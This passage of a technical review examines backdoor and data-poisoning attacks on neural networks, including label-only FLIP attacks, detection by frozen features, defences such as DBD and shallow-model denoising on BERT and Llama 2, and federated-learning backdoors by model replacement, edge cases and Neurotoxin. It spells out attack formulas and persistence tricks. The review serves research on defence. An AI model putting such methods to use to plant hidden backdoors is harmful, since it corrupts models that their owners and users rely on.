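| Data | Attack success, original labels | Attack success, 25% changed | Clean accuracy, original labels | Clean accuracy, 25% changed |
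|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 83–100% | 83–100% | 77–78% | 77–78% |
| Text | 95–100% | 97–100% | 85–88% | 85–86% |
| Audio | 92–96% | 92–97% | 88–90% | 86–89% |

Label noise did not lower the attack success rate in any of the twelve cases. The largest change was a rise of 3.7 percentage points, for one of the audio attacks.

This result agrees with the counting argument, but the test was mild. For uniform noise, the theoretical limit is 90% wrong labels with ten classes and 50% with two, so 25% is well below it. The noise hardly reduced clean accuracy, and it would be surprising if it had harmed the backdoor more than the normal task. Yu and colleagues also added the noise before the poison, so the attacker's relabelling overwrote any errors on the poisoned examples. In the worked example with 500 patched images, by contrast, annotators mislabelled some of the patched images.

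The backdoors were also strong. In a separate experiment with the BadNets patch, the attack success rate was 96% with 10% of the images poisoned and 75% with 0.5% poisoned. In another, a network reached almost 100% attack success after one pass through the data, when its clean accuracy was 49%. Attacks this strong are a poor test of whether label noise can make a weaker attack fail.

If the counting argument is right, label noise could defeat an attack that has barely enough patched images. Suppose 75 patched images are just enough, and annotators then mislabel 25% of all images, including the patched ones. About 56 of the 75 would keep the target label. It would still be by far the most common label among them, but the attack might now fail. The attacker would need to patch about 100 images for 75 to keep the target label.

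Yu and colleagues varied the poison fraction and the amount of random noise in the images, but they tested only one rate of label noise. Their results support the claim that strong backdoors survive moderate random label errors. The results don't show whether backdoors also survive when the trigger is weak, very few examples are poisoned, or the label errors fall mainly on ambiguous inputs.

They also conclude that label noise helps defences. Average detection accuracy, the share of examples that a detector correctly classifies as poisoned or clean, rose from 62.8% on normal data to 68.2% under label noise. The averages cover two detectors and all twelve attacks, and the difference was statistically significant. However, only about one example in ten was poisoned, so a detector that flagged nothing would have scored about 90%.

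One of the two detectors, activation clustering, looks for two separate groups within each class's features. On images, its accuracy rose from about 54% to 66% under label noise, but the share of poisoned images it found fell from about 45% to 30%. Flagging 45% of the images at random would give 54% accuracy, and flagging 30% would give 66%. So the detector did no better than random flagging in either condition, and its accuracy rose only because it flagged fewer images.

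The other detector, STRIP, checks whether a model's prediction stays the same when the input changes. Its accuracy on one audio attack rose from 40% to 95%, which accounts for more than two fifths of the rise in the average. This is weak evidence that noisy labels make backdoors easier to find.

### Wrong labels that create a backdoor

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that an attacker who controls only the labels can choose any trigger, even one that appears in no training image. Crowd workers who label images for a small fee could carry out this attack, called FLIP. In the main experiment, the trigger is a faint wave pattern over the whole image, and the attacker wants the model to classify trucks with this pattern as deer.

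The attack has three steps. The attacker first trains a network on a conventionally poisoned dataset, in which trucks with the wave pattern are labelled "deer", and saves its parameters at many points during training. This network stays on the attacker's computer, and the attacker uses it only to learn how training on triggered images would change a model.

The attacker then looks for labels that make clean images change the model in the same way. Starting from saved parameters $\theta_k$, one training step on a poisoned batch leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. A step on the same batch, with clean images in place of the poisoned ones and adjustable labels, leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

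$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}$$

If this were zero at every step, training on the clean images would reproduce the backdoored network exactly. At this stage, a label can be a mixture, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. Finally, the attacker picks the images whose adjusted labels give the most weight to a wrong class and assigns them that class as an ordinary label.

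In a linear classifier, clean images can stand in for triggered ones. Suppose the trigger adds 10 units of the wave pattern to a truck. Labelling that truck "deer" raises the deer weight for the pattern by $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A clean truck containing one unit of the pattern raises the same weight by 0.9 if labelled "deer", so ten such trucks raise it as much as one triggered truck. If no clean image contained any of the pattern, no choice of labels could change the weight. A label-only attack therefore needs normal data to vary along the trigger, whereas Flynn and colleagues found that a conventional trigger works best where normal data vary least.

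In deep networks, however, Jha and colleagues found that relabelling the trucks whose pixels most resembled the trigger worked little better than relabelling trucks at random. The table gives attack success rates for a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Labels changed | FLIP | Most trigger-like trucks | Random trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87% | 9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 18% | 16% |
| 1,500 | 100% | 32% | 23% |

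All three methods reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount, so the difference comes from which images get wrong labels, not how many. The images FLIP selects apparently affect the network's parameters similarly to triggered ones, even if they don't look like them. The attacker needs a partly trained network to find these images. When the network had random weights, changing 1,500 labels gave only 22% success, but training it for one pass through the poisoned data raised this to 87%.

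The attack has limits. With a trigger that alters only three pixels, changing 1,500 labels gave a 30% success rate. With the wave pattern, the success rate fell to 74% when the attacker knew only 40% of the training images and to 22% when the attacker knew 20%.

FLIP's results also don't fit the pattern that larger models are more vulnerable. The 32-layer network has about 0.5 million parameters. A wider 18-layer network with 11.4 million reached 82% attack success, and a 19-layer network with 144 million reached 70%. Labels designed for the smallest network raised attack success on the 18-layer network to 98%, so the 82% was due more to less effective labels than to the network's resistance. With the same labels, the largest network reached only 63%, but it also has a different design, so size may not be the reason for its lower attack success.

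### Checking labels with features that never learned them

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, an October 2026 audit, reproduced the main FLIP result. Changing 3% of CIFAR-10's labels gave an attack success rate of 99.7% on triggered trucks and reduced clean accuracy from 92.6% to 89.5%. A dog-to-cat version of the attack had a success rate of 94.7%.

These errors are very unevenly spread across classes. In the truck attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels belonged to trucks, so about a quarter of all trucks had the wrong label. Anyone who knew the error rates by class would find this suspicious. In the other attack, 28% of dogs had wrong labels, nearly all of them "cat", which looks more like accidental mislabelling.

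One way to find wrong labels is to compare each image's label with the labels of similar images. A network turns each image into a list of features, and the test counts how many of the 20 images with the most similar features have a different label. The audit ran this test on the dog-to-cat labels with three sets of features. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a changed label has a higher count than a randomly chosen image with a correct label, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

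| Source of the features | Score of the neighbour test |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Public image model, trained without labels and then frozen | 0.967 |
| Same network as in the first row, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The third row uses the same kind of network and the same images as the first two, which rules out the explanation that a classifier's features are always bad for this purpose. A network that has learned to call certain dogs cats places them among the cats, where their neighbours agree with the wrong label. The third row is only a control, since an owner with clean labels would not need to look for wrong ones.

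The frozen model may have worked well partly because it was already suited to this kind of picture. It classified 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly by comparing them with their neighbours. It might do worse on medical scans or satellite images, which the audit did not test.

Frozen features help tests that check whether an image fits its label, but they don't help activation clustering, which searches for a separate group of images without using labels. The poisoned network creates that group as it learns the backdoor. Within the target class, activation clustering scored 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on the frozen ones.

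### Why a better detection score can give a less safe model

The audit also involved deleting the suspicious images and retraining the network. Its best test on the frozen features compared each image's features with the average for every class. SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommend, looks for statistical outliers in the poisoned network's features.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
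|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 51.3% | 89.1% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 24.3% | 91.9% |

A network trained on clean labels already classifies 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so the backdoor in the last row is real but much weaker. Some dogs resemble cats so closely that a changed label is hard to spot. In the frozen features, cats made up at least half the neighbours of 265 dogs, while deer did not make up half the neighbours of any truck.

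The detection scores poorly predicted attack success. On dog-to-cat, the audit compared five tests on the frozen features, each deleting 2,728 images. The two tests based on class averages had the lowest detection scores, 0.951, but led to by far the lowest attack success, 23% and 26%. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored 0.959 but left attack success at 67%.

The score depends on how all 50,000 images are ranked, but a defence deletes only those at the top. Suppose one test ranks 2,000 correctly labelled images as most suspicious, followed by all 1,500 poisoned ones. Its score is $1 - 2{,}000/48{,}500$, or 0.959. Another test ranks 1,350 of the poisoned images at the top and scatters the other 150 at random among the rest, which gives a score of 0.95. If the owner deletes the 2,000 most suspicious images, the first test removes no poisoned images and the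 second removes about 1,350.

A measure that focuses on the top of the ranking separates Confident Learning from the tests based on class averages, but it does not predict every result. In some comparisons, a test that found more poisoned images still gave a slightly worse model. These differences of about three percentage points may be chance, since repeated training with the same deletions varied by almost as much. There is also reason to expect some mismatch, because 500 well-chosen labels were enough for 87% success in Jha and colleagues' experiments. A defence that finds 1,000 of 1,500 poisoned labels could therefore leave most of the backdoor in place if it misses the most effective ones.

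An attacker who knows the test can change the ranking again. When the attacker chose only dogs that the class-average test would not flag, that test found 1.4% of them, while the neighbour test found 58.5%. But avoiding detection made the attack weaker. After the owner used the class-average test to delete 5% of the data, the attack succeeded 24% of the time, about as often as the original attack after the same deletion. This attacker could choose which labels to change but did not redesign them to avoid the test, so a stronger attacker might do better.

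### Do methods for noisy labels remove triggers?

Many training methods for noisy labels discard examples with a high loss or give them less weight. Networks usually learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so a label with a high loss is likely to be wrong. A conventional backdoor can reverse this order. Li and colleagues found that, with strong triggers, the loss on poisoned examples often falls first. A filter that keeps low-loss examples then keeps the poison. If 5% of the images are poisoned and the filter discards half of the dataset but none of the poisoned images, the poisoned fraction doubles to 10%.

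*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* provides evidence of this failure. Its defence, DBD, keeps the labels of the half of the training set with the lowest loss. Four attacks still succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time when the network learned its features from the labels, as is usual, but less than 2% of the time when it learned them without labels.

DBD first removes all the labels and trains the network to give similar features to different altered versions of the same image. Nothing in this stage connects the patch with "bird", and the alterations also damage the patch. A patched frog therefore gets features close to those of other frogs. DBD then freezes the features and trains only the last layers, using all the labels. A patched frog labelled "bird" looks like an ordinary labelling error at this stage and has a high loss, as methods for noisy labels assume mislabelled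 images do. In the final stage, DBD keeps the labels with the lowest loss, removes the rest and trains the whole network on the labelled and unlabelled images.

On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, DBD reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1.0% for the BadNets patch, from 98.3% to 1.7% for a blended image, and from 98.6% to 0.4% for a subtle warping of the picture. Clean accuracy fell by two to three percentage points. For Turner and colleagues' attack, in which every label is correct, the success rate fell from 99% to below 1%, but clean accuracy fell by three to five points. On a subset of ImageNet, the success rates of the first three attacks fell below 0.4%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

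Most of the protection came from the frozen features. When the last layers were trained on them with an ordinary loss, the four attacks succeeded only 5% to 12% of the time. Replacing this loss with symmetric cross-entropy, which is designed for noisy labels, cut the success rate of the blended-image attack from 12% to 6% but made much less difference to the other three.

DBD and the October 2026 audit both rely on the idea that a label is easier to check against features learned without the suspect labels. DBD learns these features from the dataset itself, so it might also suit images unlike those a public model was trained on. It might work against FLIP too, but the DBD experiments predate that attack.

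The loss is less misleading for FLIP than for a patch, because the changed labels have no visible trigger in common. Ranking images by the trained network's loss gave a score of 0.893 on the truck-to-deer labels. But the network had by then fitted most of the wrong labels, so catching 90% of them meant deleting 14,382 correctly labelled images, compared with 69 for the class-average test on frozen features. For dog-to-cat, the numbers were 29,393 and 2,082.

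Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, use the early learning of triggers as a defence for text classifiers. Their method, a denoised product of experts, trains two models together. One is a shallow model made from the first few layers of a language model, which should learn the trigger, and the other is the main model. If the main model gives the classes probabilities $p$ and the shallow model gives them $b$, their joint prediction is

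$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \beta \log b)$$

where $\beta$ sets the influence of the shallow model. After training, the owner discards the shallow model.

Suppose a negative film review contains the trigger and is labelled "positive". The main model gives "positive" a probability of 10%, so if trained alone, it would get a push of 0.9 towards the wrong label. If the shallow model has learned the trigger and gives "positive" a probability of 99%, then with $\beta = 1$ the joint probability is about 92%. The push on the main model drops to 0.08, so it learns little from the poisoned review.

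The main model still learns something wrong from the remaining training signal, so Liu and colleagues added one of four methods for handling noisy labels. The next table shows results for the language model BERT with 20% of the data poisoned by a mixture of trigger words, a trigger sentence and a sentence structure. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by clean accuracy. R-Drop trains the model to make the same prediction when different parts of the network are switched off at random.

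| Task | No defence | Two models only | With R-Drop | With symmetric cross-entropy | Trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 97% / 90% | 28% / 90% | 13% / 90% | 26% / 91% | 21% / 91% |
| Offensive tweets | 99% / 81% | 6% / 81% | 6% / 84% | 11% / 84% | 5% / 83% |
| News topics | 100% / 94% | 10% / 90% | 10% / 91% | 19% / 94% | 2% / 94% |

The shallow model accounts for most of the protection. The methods for noisy labels mainly restored clean accuracy, and their effect on the backdoor was mixed. R-Drop reduced the attack success rate in ten of the twelve combinations of task and attack, but symmetric cross-entropy increased it in nine, so a method that helps training tolerate wrong labels can also strengthen the backdoor.

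With R-Drop, the defence also worked on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Attack success fell from over 90% to below 20% on film reviews and below 10% on offensive tweets. But the defence depends on the shallow model learning the trigger before it learns much of the normal task. Zhu, Qin and colleagues found the opposite order when they fine-tuned RoBERTa. A complex trigger might also be too hard for a shallow model. With FLIP, the training data would contain no trigger for the shallow model to learn.

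### Is a trigger different from a natural feature?

All these defences assume that poisoned data differ from normal data in some particular way. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

Researchers pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet photographs and left the correct label, "cat", unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other things with hats as cats. But a collection of photographs might well contain many cats in hats without any attacker. The researchers also found that, with unaltered training data, adding a small tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", so the ball worked as a trigger that nobody had planted.

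If an attacker and an innocent photographer could produce exactly the same dataset, a detector that uses only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Doing better requires evidence or an assumption that one origin is more likely.

Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind four groups of defences, each of which an attacker could try to violate:

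- Some look for poisoned examples that form a separate group in the network's features, but an attacker can design examples that blend in.
- Some assume a particular kind of trigger, such as a small one, and a pasted hat may not fit.
- Some assume that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones, which can be false if their labels are correct.
- Some assume that every feature the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can poison. But many useful features are rare, so these defences can guarantee safety only against small numbers of poisoned examples.

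They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature improves the model's performance on examples that have it. An effective trigger must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, because it has no effect on the model's output when there are none and determines the output when there are enough. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger.

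To estimate the strength of each feature, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attack set-ups. They then deleted the examples that seemed to share the strongest feature and trained a new network. Accuracy on triggered images was between 11% and 76% before the deletion and 83% to 85% after it, almost the same as on clean images. Clean accuracy fell by about two to three percentage points.

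The assumption failed at first in one set-up, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Each network trained on half the data, including about 1,250 poisoned images, and the backdoor worked so well that one more poisoned image made no difference. The backdoor's measured strength was therefore close to zero. Training on 30% of the data solved the problem, but an owner who doesn't know what fraction of the images is poisoned wouldn't know how much data to use.

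One possible reply is that the argument applies less to attacks with wrong labels. A person can see that a frog labelled "bird" is wrong without knowing anything about triggers, and the frozen model in the October 2026 audit does a similar check automatically. Both checks use knowledge from outside the dataset, so they avoid the argument without refuting it. They don't help with cats in hats, whose labels are correct.

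Another reply is that if a tennis ball can control a model's answers, the owner may want to fix this whether or not someone planned it. But a defence that deletes every strong feature will also delete useful ones. A few photographs of a rare dog breed can greatly improve accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature by Khaddaj and colleagues' definition.

*EX-RAY* (2021) proposes distinguishing injected backdoors from natural features by examining a kind of symmetry between features, but this still assumes that the two differ in that respect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers an attacker who trains the model instead of poisoning its data. This attacker can plant a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can use, whereas anyone might exploit a natural weakness. That difference doesn't help the owner, because the model looks exactly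 like an honestly trained one.

Ordinary label noise can also create a backdoor if the errors follow a pattern. For example, if hurried annotators label almost every dog photographed on snow as a wolf, the mislabelled images share a visible feature and a label, so they reinforce each other in training just as poisoned examples do. The model will learn to classify dogs on snow as wolves, and an attacker who notices could use snow as a trigger without having tampered with the training data.

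## How can one client's update put a backdoor into a shared model?

One client can put a backdoor into a shared model in a single round by enlarging its update enough to offset the dilution from averaging. Limiting the size of updates largely prevents this. But a backdoor can build up over many rounds from updates of ordinary size, provided honest clients have few examples that contradict it. It can remain after the attacker stops sending updates if training by honest clients hardly changes the parameters that carry it.

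### Dilution

If one of ten equally weighted clients is malicious, averaging shrinks its update to a tenth of its original size. Honest clients' training in later rounds may erase some of its remaining effect.

A simple calculation separates the two effects. Let $b_t$ be the share of the full backdoor change that is present in the shared model at round $t$. Suppose the attacker's training always brings its own copy of the model up to the full change, while an honest client's training erases a share $e$ of whatever change it receives. With one attacker among the ten clients, the next model has

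$$b_{t+1} = 0.1 + 0.9\,(1-e)\,b_t$$

With ten honest clients, it has $b_{t+1} = (1-e)\,b_t$. The table shows how much of the change is present in three situations.

| Share erased per round | After one attack round | Long-run level with an attack in every round | Ten honest rounds after the full change gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 35% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 0.1% |

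These numbers are only illustrative, because attack success in a real network is not proportional to $b$. They still show that averaging and erasure are separate obstacles, since a larger update overcomes averaging but honest clients can erase the backdoor afterwards.

### Poisoned data or a manipulated update

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, compared training honestly on poisoned data with manipulating the update itself. Ten clients shared the 60,000 images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and all took part in every round. One malicious client wanted the shared model to classify a particular sandal as a sneaker. Adding 1,000 copies of the picture, labelled "sneaker", to this client's data did not change the shared model's answer, although a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough in ordinary training.

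The client then trained directly towards the wrong answer and multiplied its update by ten to cancel the averaging. By the fourth round, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with 99% confidence, and it still became accurate on normal images. Enlarging the update from the poisoned dataset worked less well because it also magnified everything else the client had learned, which harmed the shared model.

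This experiment isolates the effect of averaging. However, the attack targets one fixed picture, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense, where a trigger has to work on new inputs.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already used enlargement to install real backdoors. In their attack, the malicious client $a$ first trains a complete model, with parameters $w_{\text{bd}}$, that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor. It then divides the resulting update by its own weight in the average:

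$$\Delta_a = \frac{n_{S_t}}{n_a}\,(w_{\text{bd}} - w_t)$$

In the federated averaging formula, the server multiplies this update by $n_a / n_{S_t}$, so the two fractions cancel and the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_{\text{bd}} + \sum_{k \in S_t,\; k \neq a} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\,\Delta_k$$

The old parameters $w_t$ cancel, leaving the attacker's model plus the honest clients' updates at their usual weights. Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly offset each other, so the server ends up with almost exactly the attacker's model. Early in training, honest updates are large and can overwrite the backdoor.

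The image experiment divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. The backdoor made the model classify cars as birds if they had a particular unusual feature, which was green paint, a racing stripe or a striped wall in the background. Only the attacker had training images with that feature. The attacker had to multiply its update by 100, because the server averaged ten updates in each round and applied only a tenth of the average. After one malicious update, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time, and accuracy on normal images did not suffer. Training on poisoned data without enlarging the update failed to introduce the backdoor in one round.

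However, the test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out images for each feature, so it is weak evidence of how well the backdoor works on other green cars.

The second experiment trained a model to predict the next word in posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users in each round. The attacker wanted it to complete certain sentences with a chosen word, for example "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". These are the results for attackers who controlled a fixed share of clients over 100 rounds:

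| Task | Clients needed with model replacement | Clients needed with poisoned data only |
|---|---|---|
| Images, for the same high attack success | 1% | 20% |
| Next word, for about 50% attack success | 0.01% | 2.5% |

For word prediction, 0.01% is eight clients, so about one round in 100 would include any of them. The figure for poisoned data is less certain because the paper's introduction gives 400 clients, or 0.5%, but model replacement needed far fewer clients on either figure.

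The attack also worked with the BadNets pixel pattern. Poisoned data left attack success at 10%, the same as a classifier that ignores the pattern. But the attacker needed 20,000 clean images to keep the model from classifying almost everything as a bird, while an average client in this experiment would hold about 500 images.

In another test, a single update installed ten word-prediction backdoors. Each worked at least 90% of the time, and accuracy on normal text fell by less than one percentage point. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that the large capacity of modern networks makes this possible, but they did not vary model size.

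Bhagoji and colleagues object that model replacement, the attack proposed by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, is ineffective before the shared model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that Bhagoji and colleagues' method causes such rapid forgetting that the attacker has to take part in every round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in deployed systems.

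### Limiting the size of updates

An enlarged update is easy to limit. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested a server that shortens any update longer than a limit $M$:

$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\; \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M\right)}$$

The length $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes. An update shorter than $M$ stays as it is. The server can also add a little random noise to the parameters, which may weaken a backdoor that depends on precise values.

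One experiment used handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each writer was a client, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read sevens by 30 particular writers as ones. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens, so their training worked against the backdoor.

In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2, so limiting the length to 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. The limit also prevented one attacker among 30 equally weighted clients from moving the shared model by more than 0.1 per round. This stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on normal digits, even though the attacker knew the limit and took part in every round. A limit of 5 was not enough by itself, but adding noise made it more effective.

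*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, a 2020 paper, reproduced the experiment. Attack success was about 88% after 300 rounds without a defence and 16% with a limit of 5 and added noise. This defence worked less well on other tasks. With a limit of 10, between 60% and 70% of attacks on Reddit comments still succeeded. On tweets, attack success was 43% with a limit of 15 and 35% with the same limit and added noise.

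Choosing the limit is part of the difficulty, and Sun and colleagues give no rule for it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tested a similar combination of limits and noise on word prediction and found that settings strict enough to stop their attack also made the model much less accurate.

Attacks also worked better when attackers controlled more of the clients. Sun and colleagues compared attackers who controlled 3.3% of clients, which put one compromised client in each round on average, with attackers who controlled 0.33%, which put one in every ten rounds. They conclude that attacks become less successful when the share falls below 1%, but they tested only two values, so this threshold is rough. In a phone application with ten million users, 1% would be 100,000 compromised phones.

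### Rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied in *Attack of the Tails* that an attacker can choose a backdoor that honest clients have little chance to correct. Their "edge-case backdoors" affect inputs that look ordinary to a person but are so rare that few or no honest clients have them. The attacker adds no pattern to the input, because its rare feature acts as the trigger.

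| Task | Clients | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A randomly chosen class |
| Tweets | 1,948 | Praise mentioning the director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | A negative word |

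In the reported experiments, the attacks worked on all five tasks when between 0.5% and 1% of clients were malicious. Even clients that only poisoned their data, without manipulating the update, could gradually install a backdoor despite a limit on update size. When attackers took part less often, the backdoor still appeared, but only after longer training.

Wang and colleagues tested whether rarity was the reason by giving some of the rare examples, with correct labels, to honest clients. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest clients' share of these examples grew from zero to 50% and then 90%. It was still fairly strong at 50%, so the attacker does not need to be the only client with such inputs.

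The dilution calculation could explain why the two groups reached such different conclusions. Suppose the attacker takes part in one round out of ten. If honest clients erase 10% of the change per round, the backdoor never gets beyond about 15% of its full strength. If they erase nothing, each attack closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full strength, which the backdoor eventually reaches. The share of attackers therefore limits the backdoor's final strength when honest clients have examples that contradict it, but mainly affects how fast it grows when they don't.

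The reply does not solve the problem of scale, since 0.5% of ten million phones is still 50,000. Edge-case backdoors are designed to affect few inputs, but Wang and colleagues point out that the errors could fall mainly on small groups of people, such as those with unusual handwriting.

### A theorem that assumes a very wide layer

Wang and colleagues also proved a connection between backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Their theorem gives conditions under which changing the network's weights instead can cause the same mistake on the original input.

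Take one layer of a fully connected network, with weights $W$. Let $x_j$ be the list of numbers that the layer receives for input $j$, and let $\tilde{x}_j$ be the list it would receive for the adversarial version of that input. The attacker looks for new weights $W'$ that satisfy

$$W' x_j = W x_j \ \text{ for normal inputs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad W' x_j = W \tilde{x}_j \ \text{ for rare inputs}$$

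The first condition keeps every normal answer unchanged. The second gives the rest of the network the same values it would have received from the adversarial version, so it makes the same mistake.

These are linear equations, and they always have a solution if the lists $x_j$ are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others. The theorem assumes this for at least one layer. It also gives an upper bound on the size of the change needed:

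$$\lVert W' - W \rVert \leq \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of rare inputs, $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the adversarial changes, and $\rho$ is close to zero when the lists are almost dependent. The bound also assumes that no layer enlarges its inputs.

Independence is a strong assumption because it requires a layer to receive at least as many numbers as there are inputs in total. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the attack's 784 airline images, the layer would need to receive at least 50,784 numbers. The final layer of the network that Wang and colleagues attacked receives only 512. The theorem therefore applies to extreme over-parameterisation and does not explain why their attack succeeded on that layer.

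The assumption is also stronger than a backdoor requires. In the two-dimensional example used earlier for Manoj and Blum's theory, the three inputs $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$ can't be independent. Yet changing the weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$ leaves both clean scores unchanged and reverses the answer for $(1, 3)$. The rare input only has to have a component that normal inputs lack, which is how spare capacity arises in that theory.

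Even where the assumption holds, the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. It covers a fixed list of normal inputs, not new ones, and does not show that averaged updates will lead to those weights.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of model size more directly by inserting the same backdoor into networks of different widths. On CIFAR-10, a wide version of the network learned the backdoor more easily than a thin one. On tweets, they varied the length of the model's internal lists of numbers from 25 to 200. The backdoor was easy to insert at 100 or more and harder below that, but the smaller models were also worse at the normal task. This is good evidence that capacity helps an attacker install a backdoor, which is a separate question from how long the backdoor lasts.

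### Why a backdoor can outlast the attacker

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that attack success declined in the rounds after their single malicious update, faster for some backdoors than for others. The backdoor based on a striped wall lasted longer than the one based on green cars, which they think looked more like honest clients' images. Backdoors based on sentences that began with common phrases also faded faster, although even a weak one kept working for more than 20 rounds.

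In the word-prediction model, about 94% of the parameters belong to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. A client changes a word's embedding only if the word occurs in that client's data. If few people write about Astoria, few updates change its embedding.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, tested this idea in other parts of networks. Earlier work had found that a small number of parameters account for most of the size of honest updates. The Neurotoxin attack kept the backdoor out of the parameters that honest clients had recently changed most. The paper measured the backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the last attack before attack success fell below 50%.

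In the main experiment, the model predicted the next word in Reddit text. For 40 to 100 rounds, one of the ten clients in each round was malicious. The server limited the size of updates throughout. The table gives the range of backdoor lifespans, in rounds, across three groups of trigger phrases.

| Rounds with an attacker | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11–18 | 54–70 |
| 60 | 18–63 | 105–147 |
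| 80 | 44–124 | 123–235 |
| 100 | 55–159 | 173–235 |

Both attacks had the same number of malicious updates, so the longer lifespans come from the choice of parameters. The advantage shrank with longer attacks, and for one group of phrases it almost disappeared when the attack lasted 100 rounds (lifespans of 159 and 173 rounds). Avoiding too many parameters made the backdoor disappear sooner than with the ordinary attack. When the attack avoided the 45% of parameters that honest clients changed most, the backdoor was gone within 16 rounds for all three groups.

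Adding random noise also tested this explanation. Noise affects all parameters equally, so it should do relatively more damage to a backdoor that honest updates otherwise leave alone. As predicted, it cut the backdoor's lifespan from 70 to 41 rounds for Neurotoxin and from 17 to 13 for the ordinary attack.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues also measured how sharply the error on backdoor inputs rises when the parameters shift slightly. On CIFAR-10, one standard measure of this sharpness was 899 for the ordinary attack, whose backdoor lasted 116 rounds, and 210 for Neurotoxin, whose backdoor lasted 405. A flatter error surface lets the parameters drift further before the backdoor fails. Consistent with this, *PerDoor* (2022) found that the parameters carrying its backdoor varied less from round to round than the others, even after the attack had changed them.

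*Chameleon* (2023) points out that honest clients' images with the target label can also reinforce a backdoor and slow forgetting. It still concludes that the model will eventually forget any backdoor, however strong the attacker.

Newer attacks have made backdoors last much longer. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients were active for 100 rounds, and attack success then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds on a server without defences. *DOPA* (2025) reports that, with only one malicious client, attack success stayed close to 100% throughout 2,000 rounds under several server defences, and the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under a stricter one.

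How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the attack success rate below which it counts as gone. *STAIN-FL* (August 2026) found that attack success fell quickly while it was above 40% but then stayed at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent case, it had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds without an attacker. A lifespan measured at a 50% threshold would leave out this later period. But some of the remaining 20% could be ordinary mistakes, so it should be compared with the error rate of a model that nobody attacked.

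### Is spare capacity the reason?

In the simplest case, spare capacity explains why a backdoor lasts. If a pixel is dark in every honest client's images, like the corner pixel in BadNets, training on those images never changes the weights for that pixel. A backdoor in those weights would stay indefinitely unless the training procedure shrinks unused weights.

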